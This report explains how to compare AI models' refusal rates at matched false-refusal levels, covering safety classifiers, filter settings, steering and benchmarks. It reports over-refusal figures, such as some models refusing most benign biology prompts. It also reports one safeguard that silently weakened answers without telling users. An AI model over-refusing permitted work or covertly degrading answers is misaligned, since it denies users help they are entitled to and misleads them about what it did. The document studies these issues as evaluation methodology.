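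From December 2025 to January 2026, the team tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without affecting users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The first stage saves money because a mistaken flag there only leads to a second check. If the evaluator lowers only the final threshold in a sweep, the system can't refuse more than the 5.5% that the probe sends on, so a higher target would require lowering the probe's threshold too.

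For some of the tests, Cunningham and colleagues matched classifiers by the same procedure used to match models. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and then compared how well the classifiers stopped attacks.

The table covers four systems from the study. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight harmful questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

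| System | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two separate classifiers in stages | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The team calibrated the first two systems to the same refusal rate on WildChat, but the match did not hold on production traffic, where the older system refused nearly twice as much. The newer system still leads, because it refused less and had fewer vulnerabilities per query. But the evidence for better protection is weak. With so few vulnerabilities, chance could explain the difference between the oldest system and any one of the newer ones.

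The probe also had a weakness that did not show up when matching on WildChat. When the team calibrated it to the same 0.1% on WildChat as the separate classifiers, it stopped attacks almost as well as the better of them, but it flagged more benign scientific requests.

Of the four systems, the first guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4 and the last Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model between the first two systems matters little, because the classifier mainly determines how well the whole system resists attack. If that is true, an evaluator who puts such a filter around every model will learn little about the models. A probe reads one particular model's activations, so an evaluator can't simply move it to another model, and only an external classifier can serve as a common filter.

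### Detection at low false-positive rates

A classifier's average accuracy is a poor guide to its performance in a matched comparison. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that either gave a verdict at once or wrote out their reasoning first. It measured recall (the share of harmful texts flagged) at a fixed false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts flagged).

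One of the classifiers was a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned to recognise unsafe requests and replies. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But when the team set the threshold to allow at most 1% false positives, recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

This happened because reasoning pushed the scores towards 0 and 1. One harmless request was for a video script about making money with AI. The classifier initially gave it a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised this to 99% as it reasoned about online scams. A strict threshold can't separate a mistake like that from a correct detection, because both have almost the same score.

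For a match at 3% false refusal, the reasoning classifier would be a worse filter than the direct one, though it looks strong at its default threshold. To raise model B from 2% to about 3% false refusal, the filter can block 1% of its benign answers. If each classifier had the recall given above on B's harmful answers, the formulas imply that B would comply with 10.3% of harmful requests using the reasoning classifier and 7.2% using the direct one. At its default threshold, the reasoning classifier flagged 15.3% of harmless texts and 76.9% of harmful ones. At those rates, B's false-refusal rate would be 17% and its harmful compliance 2.8%.

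The gap between the two modes narrowed as Chegini and colleagues allowed more false positives. An evaluator should therefore choose the filter by its recall near the value of g that the match requires. An evaluator could also average the scores from both modes. On the related task of spotting answers that a source text does not support, the average generally matched or beat the better mode.

Recall also depends on how the classifier's score is produced. Some evaluators ask a classifier to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model run here without reasoning, average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with token probabilities. On several datasets, stated confidence gave zero recall. Chegini and colleagues suggest that models use too few distinct numbers, so the threshold moves in large steps. Token probabilities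 allow much smaller steps.

### A guard on five Arabic-capable models

A filter that works well in one language may be weak in another. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested five models on 10,823 benign and 1,254 harmful prompts in Arabic. They tested each model with and without Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta that doesn't officially support Arabic, before and after fine-tuning the model on a mix of helpful answers and refusals. The table gives the refusal rates.

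| Model | Version | Benign refused: no guard | Benign refused: guard | Harmful refused: no guard | Harmful refused: guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | Original | 19.4% | 19.4% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| ALLaM 7B | Fine-tuned | 16.5% | 16.9% | 92.3% | 89.2% |
| Fanar 9B | Original | 28.8% | 5.4% | 74.7% | 82.2% |
| Fanar 9B | Fine-tuned | 14.0% | 22.0% | 90.0% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 10.6% | 14.0% | 79.6% | 81.7% |
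| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 22.0% | 18.5% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Original | 9.5% | 10.1% | 71.1% | 72.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Fine-tuned | 22.6% | 14.8% | 92.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Original | 8.3% | 8.8% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 18.6% | 11.6% | 92.4% | 86.9% |

For four of the original models, the results are consistent with a weak filter that only adds refusals. By the combined-rate formula, the guard blocked at most 4% of the benign prompts that these models had not refused, and between 3% and 10% of the harmful ones. The second figure is not quite h, because the study counted refusals rather than harmful help. Matching all five models by filter alone would require a target of at least 28.8%, Fanar's original false-refusal rate. At the setting tested, the guard left the other four below 20%.

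The remaining results don't fit the formula. Adding the guard lowered Fanar's false-refusal rate by 23 points, and after fine-tuning, it lowered refusal of harmful prompts in every model except Fanar. A filter that only blocks replies can't lower either rate. Perhaps the set-up replaced some of the models' refusals, or the models wrote new replies for the guarded test. An evaluator who sees either rate fall after adding a filter should look for such a cause before using the figures. Scoring saved replies instead of generating new ones rules out some possible causes.

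Zbib and colleagues also used a refusal direction as a classifier. They scored each prompt by its activations along the direction and tuned a separate threshold for each model on 512 other prompts. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.91 and 0.96, but tuning every threshold the same way did not match the models' false-refusal rates, which ranged from 6.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 27.5% for ALLaM. A single threshold would not have worked either, because each model's scores had a different scale, which made the tuned thresholds range from 0.4 to 61.6.

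The false-refusal rate is much harder to control with fine-tuning than with a threshold. When the team trained the models only on refusals, Llama's false-refusal rate was 26.5% after five steps and 100% after ten. Mixing in helpful answers kept the rate from jumping to 100%, but every new mixture required another training run.

### Separating the filter's blocks from the model's refusals

A single refusal rate for a guarded system doesn't show whether the filter or the model refused. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted filter blocks and model refusals separately for two open models behind the same text filter. The filter checked each request before the model saw it and sent a fixed message when it blocked one. The team could therefore count the blocks by searching for that message and have a judge identify the model's refusals among the other replies.

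The filter's share of all refusals depended on what it could read:

| What the filter could read | Blocks per 100 requests | Model refusals per 100 requests | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
| The request as a real system would receive it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| A plain version that a real system would not have | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

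The 99% includes requests that the models would have refused anyway, because the filter acted first. Measuring what the filter added requires running the models without it. Unfiltered, the two models gave harmful answers to between 39% and 60% of the requests. The filter cut that rate by 16% to 39% of its original value when it read what a real system would receive, and by about 98% when it read the plain version.

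These reductions estimate h for one filter, on the same models and harmful requests. A matched comparison that gave the filter the plain version would therefore greatly exaggerate its protection and make the models look more alike than they are in use. The evaluator should give the filter exactly the text it would receive in the product.

Guarded systems can also look safe by refusing nearly everything. In a separate test by Zhang, Guan and colleagues, the set-up with the lowest rate of successful attacks on Google's Gemini models also refused between 74% and 100% of comparable benign requests. For a matched comparison, it is best to report F, g, C and h for each model, so that readers can see how much of the result came from the model and how much from the filter.

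### Filters that customers can adjust

Several providers let customers set a filter's threshold. According to Google's *Safety settings* documentation for Gemini developers, customers can turn off the filter for each kind of harm or set it to block content with a high, at least medium, or at least low probability of being unsafe. The adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Other protections, such as those for child safety, are always on.

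Microsoft grades content by severity instead, as safe, low, medium or high, in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Microsoft says its text filter blocks content at medium severity and above by default. All customers can change the threshold, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter partly or fully off. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers set the strength of its filters, which sort requests and replies into four levels of confidence that they are harmful.

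A setting called "medium" means different things on different services. It may refer to the probability of harm on one and its severity on another, so using the same label everywhere would not match the models' false-refusal rates. The evaluator still has to measure each one. The settings are also coarse, so reaching the target rate may require mixing results from two neighbouring settings, as with system prompts.

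A classifier's underlying scores would allow finer threshold steps. Google's *Safety and content filters*, the documentation for its cloud service, describes a setting that blocks nothing but returns probability and severity scores, so customers can apply their own thresholds. Not all customers have access to this setting, and turning the filter off completely also removes the scores. The documentation describes the scores as rounded to one decimal place but shows examples with many more digits. If they are rounded, a sweep would have at most eleven levels. Microsoft can also return its filter's labels when blocking is off, but severity labels alone would not allow a finer sweep than the filter's existing thresholds.

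Google does not update the adjustable filter for a model version it has already released, which makes it easier to repeat a test later. But a new version may come with a different filter. If the results change between versions, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model, the filter or both caused the change unless they also test both versions with the adjustable filter off.

The way a service reports blocks can also distort the false-refusal rate. In the developer version of Gemini, Google returns an error instead of the content when a filter blocks a request or reply. Many test scripts skip calls that end in an error. Such a script would leave the filter's false refusals out of the rate, and an evaluator trying to reach the target rate would then make the filter too strict.

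## Whether a shifted model still represents the product

An evaluator who moves a refusal control tests a slightly different system from the one being sold. How much that matters depends on what the comparison is about.

A hospital that plans to buy a chatbot and use it unchanged needs to know how the product behaves as shipped. Controlling for refusal doesn't help here, because any shift replaces the system the hospital would be using. The evaluator should test each product at its default setting and report both error rates.

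A software company building an assistant on a provider's model needs to know how the product would behave in configurations the company could set up, so the relevant controls are the ones it could use itself. These are usually system prompts, the provider's filter settings and any filter the company adds. Steering is relevant only if the company runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

A researcher may instead want to know how well each maker's model would separate harmful requests from benign ones if every maker had aimed for the same false-refusal rate. Most of those models don't exist, so researchers can only estimate how they would behave by shifting the existing ones. Steering and refusal-token thresholds probably give the best estimates because they change when the model itself refuses, whereas an output classifier adds a separate judgement.

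### The case for shifting

A model's default refusal behaviour reflects both its ability to recognise harm and a policy choice about how many false refusals to accept. Makers change that policy from one release to the next. *RefusalBench* contains an example from biology. Each of its 47 sets of three prompts applies the same protein-design task to a benign human protein, a protein from a more worrying pathogen, and a "dual-use" target such as a toxin. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.3% of the benign prompts, and its successor, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6%. Both refused all the dual-use prompts. Only the newer model refused in 112 trials, and only the older model refused in one. A lower refusal threshold would produce much the same pattern, since it adds refusals and removes none.

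Customers can change the policy even more. *RefusalBench* ran five models on 36 of its prompts under several system prompts. Amazon's Nova Pro refused nothing without a system prompt. When told to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents, and to refuse when in doubt, it refused 86.7% of the time. Two thirds of the prompts had a borderline or dual-use target and the rest were benign, so Nova must have refused at least 60% of the benign ones. A customer could learn very little from its default rate about an assistant with strict instructions.

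### Users meet the default

Most chatbot users never adjust a refusal control, so a matched comparison doesn't describe their experience. Google tells developers that the default behaviour of its Gemini models covers most uses, and that they should change the safety filters only if their application consistently requires it.

This is a good reason to publish the default results, but the matched ones are still useful. Someone who sees that Opus 4.7 refuses more than Opus 4.6 may want to know whether the newer model recognises danger any better, and the default rates don't show that. Defaults can also change between releases, and a buyer who relied on Opus 4.6's false-refusal rate would have badly misjudged the next release.

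### A shift may change more than refusals

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured how adding one of 11 defences changes six small open models. The defences are meant to stop people from tricking a model into giving harmful help, but each can also change how often the model refuses, so they work as refusal controls too.

The table covers two of the models and four of the defences. A perplexity filter blocks requests with statistically unusual wording. Self-Exam checks the reply before releasing it. Intention Analysis analyses the user's intent before answering, and Self-Defend also examines the request first. The refusal columns count only full refusals. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

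| Model | Defence | Unsafe XSTest prompts accepted | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Ordinary requests refused | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity filter | 7.0% | 18.0% | 42.9% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-Exam | 7.5% | 19.2% | 5.1% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Intention Analysis | 2.0% | 14.0% | 9.1% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-Defend | 1.5% | 17.2% | 4.4% | 81% |
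| Mistral 7B v0.3 | None | 28.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 11.6% | 43.3% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Self-Exam | 25.6% | 4.8% | 3.5% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 5.2% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Self-Defend | 1.0% | 80.8% | 67.7% | 1% |

Mistral with Intention Analysis is the worrying case. The share of unsafe prompts it accepted fell from 28% to 14%, but its mathematics score also fell, from 55% to 1%. Refusals don't seem to explain the lower score, because the model refused only 2.8% of ordinary requests. Perhaps it discussed the user's intentions instead of solving the problem. A model that has stopped solving school mathematics may also have stopped giving competent harmful help, so the lower acceptance rate doesn't show that it became better at recognising harm.

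The damage depends on both the model and the defence. Self-Defend cut Llama's acceptance of unsafe prompts by four fifths and left its mathematics score unchanged, but it ruined Mistral's mathematics score. An evaluator can't assume that a control that was harmless on one model will be harmless on another.

Some defences would also make the product impractical. SmoothLLM, which sends several altered copies of each request through the model, raised response time and energy use by more than 400% on Llama. Few companies would sell a chatbot like that, so its results would be weak evidence about a product a customer might configure.

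Zhang and colleagues recommend rule-based defences such as the perplexity filter as the safest default for general assistants, because they preserve accuracy and add little overhead. This is hard to accept, because the filter blocked over 40% of ordinary requests and barely reduced acceptance of unsafe prompts. Refusing XSTest prompts at random, at the same false-refusal rate, would have lowered Mistral's acceptance of unsafe prompts to about 25%, compared with 27.5% for the filter.

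None of this rules out shifting a model. Its abilities are easy to measure, and some ways of shifting it, such as changing an output classifier's threshold or removing a false-refusal vector, barely affect them.

Changes in tone, or in the danger of harmful answers, are harder to detect because a compliance rate counts all harmful answers alike. A cautious system prompt might leave the rate unchanged but make each answer vaguer. The evaluator can have a judge grade how specific and useful the answers are on harmful prompts that the model answered both before and after the shift. If the grades fall, the shift has changed the answers as well as the number of refusals.

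### A retrained model may differ from a shifted one

A maker that wanted a different false-refusal rate might retrain the model, which could change its ROC curve. Successive releases show that the curve changes only some of the time. In the AgentAbstain results, DeepSeek's new generation differed from the previous one mostly in its criterion, while OpenAI's also discriminated better. Dong and colleagues trained models to imitate steered copies, and their results suggest that training can reproduce a shift in the criterion without much effect on sensitivity, at least for decisions about using tools.

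A maker could also ship the shifted model, for example by adding the same system prompt or steering vector. So at that false-refusal rate, a competent maker would not have to accept a harmful compliance rate much higher than the shifted model's. Retraining might achieve a lower rate, and if it resulted in a higher one, the maker could ship the shifted model instead.

Makers don't always do as well as this argument assumes. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusal of *RefusalBench*'s borderline prompts rose from 91.5% to 96.2%. Adding refusals at random until the false-refusal rate reached 76.6% would have raised the borderline refusal rate to about 97%. The comparison is rough, because the older model already refused nearly all the borderline prompts except those about writing analysis scripts, but it gives no sign that the extra refusals were well targeted. The change may also have come from Anthropic's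 filters rather than the model, since the benchmark tests what customers reach through the provider's service.

### What outsiders can change

A comparison of configurable products should use only the controls that customers have. These vary a lot between providers.

| Control | Where customers can use it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Nearly everywhere, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Amazon |
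| Logit bias | OpenAI, if the chosen model supports it; any open-weight model |
| Provider's own filter | Google, Microsoft and AWS, at adjustable levels; Anthropic, through access programmes for approved customers |
| Weights | NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super and Meta's Llama 3.3, among others |

The system prompt is the only control that all of them share. *RefusalBench* sent the same system prompt to 19 models, and no provider returned an error. Logit bias is less dependable. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so an evaluator needs to check each setting on the exact model under test. Google's adjustable filters are off by default on recent Gemini models, so customers can use them to raise the false-refusal rate but not to lower it.

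Unequal access can bias a comparison even between identical models. Suppose two copies of model B from the earlier examples each refuse 2% of benign requests and comply with 12% of harmful ones. One is open, and the evaluator steers it smoothly along its equal-variance curve to a 10% false-refusal rate, where it complies with 2.6% of harmful requests. The other is closed, and the only system prompt that makes it noticeably stricter raises its false-refusal rate to 20%, where it complies with about 0.9% of harmful requests. To reach 10% on average, the evaluator has to use the strict prompt on four ninths of requests and the original one on the rest. The closed copy then complies with about 7.0% of harmful requests, nearly three times as many as the open copy.

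The bias can also go the other way. If steering makes the open copy worse at telling requests apart, as strong steering did to Gemma, the closed copy will look better only because nobody could steer it. The direction of the bias is hard to predict.

The main comparison should therefore rely on the shared pool of system prompts. The evaluator can also steer the open models and report those results separately. If an open model's harmful compliance at the matched rate is 4% with prompts and 3% with steering, the choice of control changes the result by about one percentage point for that model. The effect on closed models is unknown, but a large gap on the open ones would be a warning that the closed models' results may also depend on the control used.

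Even the shared control sometimes has little effect. In the *RefusalBench* experiment with different system prompts, the overall refusal rate varied by at most 5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 6.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 27 to 87 points for the three models from other companies. Most of the Claude refusals were filter blocks from Anthropic's service, which a system prompt apparently can't undo. Telling Sonnet that the user was a credentialed researcher even raised its refusal rate on benign prompts from 41.7% to 61.7%. An outsider who wanted to match Sonnet on those prompts would have to make the other models much stricter.

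When a provider blocks a request, evaluators also can't see whether the model itself would have refused. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent. The providers' interfaces refused so many requests that LatchBio had only a small sample of the agents' own decisions, and it calls the resulting estimates preliminary.

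### Claude Fable 5 and requests that go to another model

Some products pass suspicious requests to a different model instead of refusing them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

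A flagged request from a developer's program returned a refusal by default, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026). To get the fallback to Opus instead, the program had to specify it in every request, because no setting turned it on for a whole account.

The same classifier can therefore give very different false-refusal rates, depending on whether flagged questions go to a fallback model. Suppose it flags 300 of 1,000 benign biology questions, and Fable refuses 10 of the other 700. With Opus as the fallback, Opus answers 280 of the flagged questions and refuses 20, so the system refuses 30 in total, or 3%. Without the fallback, the system refuses all 300 flagged questions as well as Fable's 10, or 31%. Both figures are correct, but with the fallback, 28% of the questions are answered by a weaker model than the one the user chose.

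The fallback can also change the harm result. If the classifier flags 95 of 100 harmful requests, Opus might give harmful help with five of those, and Fable with one of the five the classifier missed. Harmful compliance would be 6% with the fallback and 1% if flagged requests were simply refused. The six answers may not be equally serious, since Opus is the older model and is less able to help with an attack.

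With the fallback on, the classifier's threshold gives little control over refusals. Even if the classifier flagged every benign question, the false-refusal rate in this example would rise only to about 7%, assuming that Opus refused the additional questions as often as it refused the first 300, so no threshold could bring the system to a matched rate of 10%.

The simplest solution is to test Fable through the developer interface without the fallback, where a blocked request is an ordinary refusal. To describe what most chatbot users get, the evaluator should keep the fallback and report how often benign requests get an answer from Fable, an answer from the weaker model, or a refusal. If the evaluator then matches on refusals alone, they should report the share of answers from the weaker model alongside the result.

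A careless test could credit Opus's answers to Fable. Each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, but Bricken and colleagues warn that analytics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. After one fallback, later messages in the same conversation can go straight to Opus without a new marker, so each test prompt needs its own conversation. If the classifier triggers a fallback partway through a reply, Opus continues from what Fable has already written, and a judge may be scoring text from both models.

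The mix-up would matter most in the areas where evaluators look for harm. Anthropic's launch assessment found that Fable performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers sent so many of the requests to Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5 would be better for comparing the underlying models, since it is the same model as Fable with some safeguards lifted, but Anthropic gave it only to a small group of approved organisations.

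According to the programmer Simon Willison, an early safeguard on Fable could, without telling the user, weaken its answers to requests for help with developing advanced language models. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback. A false-refusal rate doesn't count answers weakened in this way, so finding them requires testing the quality of replies to benign requests in the affected areas.

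The safeguards have also changed while the product's name stayed the same. When Anthropic restored access to Fable after a suspension, it added a classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that fallbacks on biology had dropped by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. By then, flagged requests went to the newer Opus 5. Two evaluations of "Claude Fable 5" from different months could differ because of these changes alone.

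The August update also shows how a maker changes its refusal rate in practice. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless biology, produced new training data from them and retrained the classifier, rather than just raising a threshold. It says the new version is better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones and still generally catches the harmful ones. Sweeping the old classifier's threshold would probably have shown more missed harm for the same drop in false positives. The announcement gives no detection rates, though, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

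According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 now pass a narrow set of risky requests to a less capable model or block them, as Fable does.

### RefusalBench as a comparison without shifting

Given these difficulties, an evaluator might prefer to leave every model as it is. The main test in *RefusalBench* does this, except that it gives all the models the same short system prompt asking for complete answers. The team ran each of the 141 prompts five times on every model. They also wrote 15 clearly dangerous prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse.

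On the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their false-refusal rates ran from 3% to 91%. These models were nearly matched on harm instead of on false refusals, without any shifting. The table shows six of them. It leaves out Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, whose results are nearly the same as Sonnet 4.6's, and Opus 4.8, which a partly different panel of judges scored later.

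| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Clearly dangerous refused | J from dual-use | J from clearly dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
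| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The last two columns give Youden's J, the correct-refusal rate minus the false-refusal rate, which the chain-of-thought study also uses for its ranking. The choice of harmful prompts changes the ranking a lot. Gemini scores well above Sonnet when J is calculated on the clearly dangerous prompts, as on the leaderboard, but far below it when J is calculated on the dual-use prompts, as in the paper's main analysis.

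The near-match on clearly dangerous prompts is limited evidence. A model that refused all 75 trials could still have a true refusal rate as low as 95%, and the prompts are too easy to distinguish good models from very good ones. Grok and Opus 4.7 both refused 100% of them, but Grok failed to refuse 18% of the dual-use prompts, while Opus refused them all.

Grok and Gemini also refuse nearly the same share of benign prompts, so their dual-use results are comparable without any shift. Grok refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and Gemini only 17.0%, but both gave full answers to exactly 16.2%. Gemini gave partial answers with caveats to 64.3%, and Grok to only 2.1%. How much the two models differ in discrimination depends on how dangerous those partial answers are, and *RefusalBench* says that only a separate study of their content could settle this. The dual-use prompts also describe legitimate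 research, so a refusal isn't always the right response.

J is a difference between two refusal rates, so it changes when a model becomes stricter. If Grok refused 32.3% of benign prompts, as Sonnet does, an equal-variance curve through its measured rates predicts that it would refuse about 99% of dual-use prompts. Its J would fall from 0.79 to 0.67, about the same as Sonnet's 0.68. With a slope of 0.6 instead of 1, Grok would refuse about 96% and Sonnet would be ahead. Grok's lead on J may therefore mean only that its default strictness is more useful.

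The same applies to Opus 4.7. *RefusalBench* describes the fall in J from 0.67 to 0.23 between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 as a 65% reduction in the quality of discrimination. But Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so J had to fall if 4.7 became any stricter. The drop matters to researchers whose harmless requests are refused, but it isn't enough to show that Opus became worse at recognising danger.

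A measure that didn't depend on how readily a model refuses would make shifting unnecessary. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) proposes one, the Refusal Index, for factual questions, where a good model declines when it would otherwise answer wrongly. In tests of 16 models on five datasets, the index stayed stable as refusal rates changed and ranked the models consistently. It would need separate testing on harmful requests, because refusing those well requires a model to recognise danger rather than its own ignorance.

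### Checks on a shifted model

The most useful check is to bring the same model to the same false-refusal rate with two different controls. In the defence study, four defences each brought Llama 3.1 8B's false-refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts to between 14% and 19%. The model accepted 1.5% of unsafe prompts with Self-Defend, 2.0% with Intention Analysis (a difference of one prompt in 200), 7.0% with the perplexity filter and 7.5% with Self-Exam. An evaluator who had tried only Self-Exam would have concluded that making Llama stricter does not reduce the share of unsafe prompts it accepts.

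If switching controls changes measured harm by more than the models being compared differ, the result mostly reflects the choice of control. When one control is clearly better, it is reasonable to use that one, provided every model gets the same opportunity. An outsider who needs to make a closed model stricter can try both a system prompt and an external output classifier and compare the results. If the model has to become looser, the system prompt may be the only control available, and the evaluator should report that they couldn't compare controls.

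The shifted model must also keep its ordinary abilities at the matched setting. Counting refusals on everyday requests is not enough to check this, because Mistral with Intention Analysis passed that test but lost its ability to do mathematics. A short test of general ability is enough to catch such a collapse. If the harmful prompts require a particular skill, such as writing code, the evaluator should also test that skill on harmless tasks.

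The shift should be small. Under the equal-variance model, the change in the criterion is the difference between the z-values of a model's false-refusal rates before and after the shift. If the evaluator matches A and B at 4.8%, each moves by 0.39, about half the 0.77 that A needs to reach 2%. At 4.8%, A complies with about 10.4% of harmful requests and B with about 5.9%. However, neither model is then in the form that people use. The evaluator can also match the models twice, once at each model's default rate. If the same model is ahead both times, the result probably doesn't depend on the size of the shift.

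The unshifted rates should appear in the same table as the matched ones:

| Model | As sold: false refusal | As sold: harmful compliance | At 4.8% false refusal: harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 10.4% |
| B | 2% | 12% | 5.9% |

A hospital that wants the fewest harmful answers from an unmodified product would choose A. A company that can set its own refusal rate would choose B, as long as it can use the control used for the last column.
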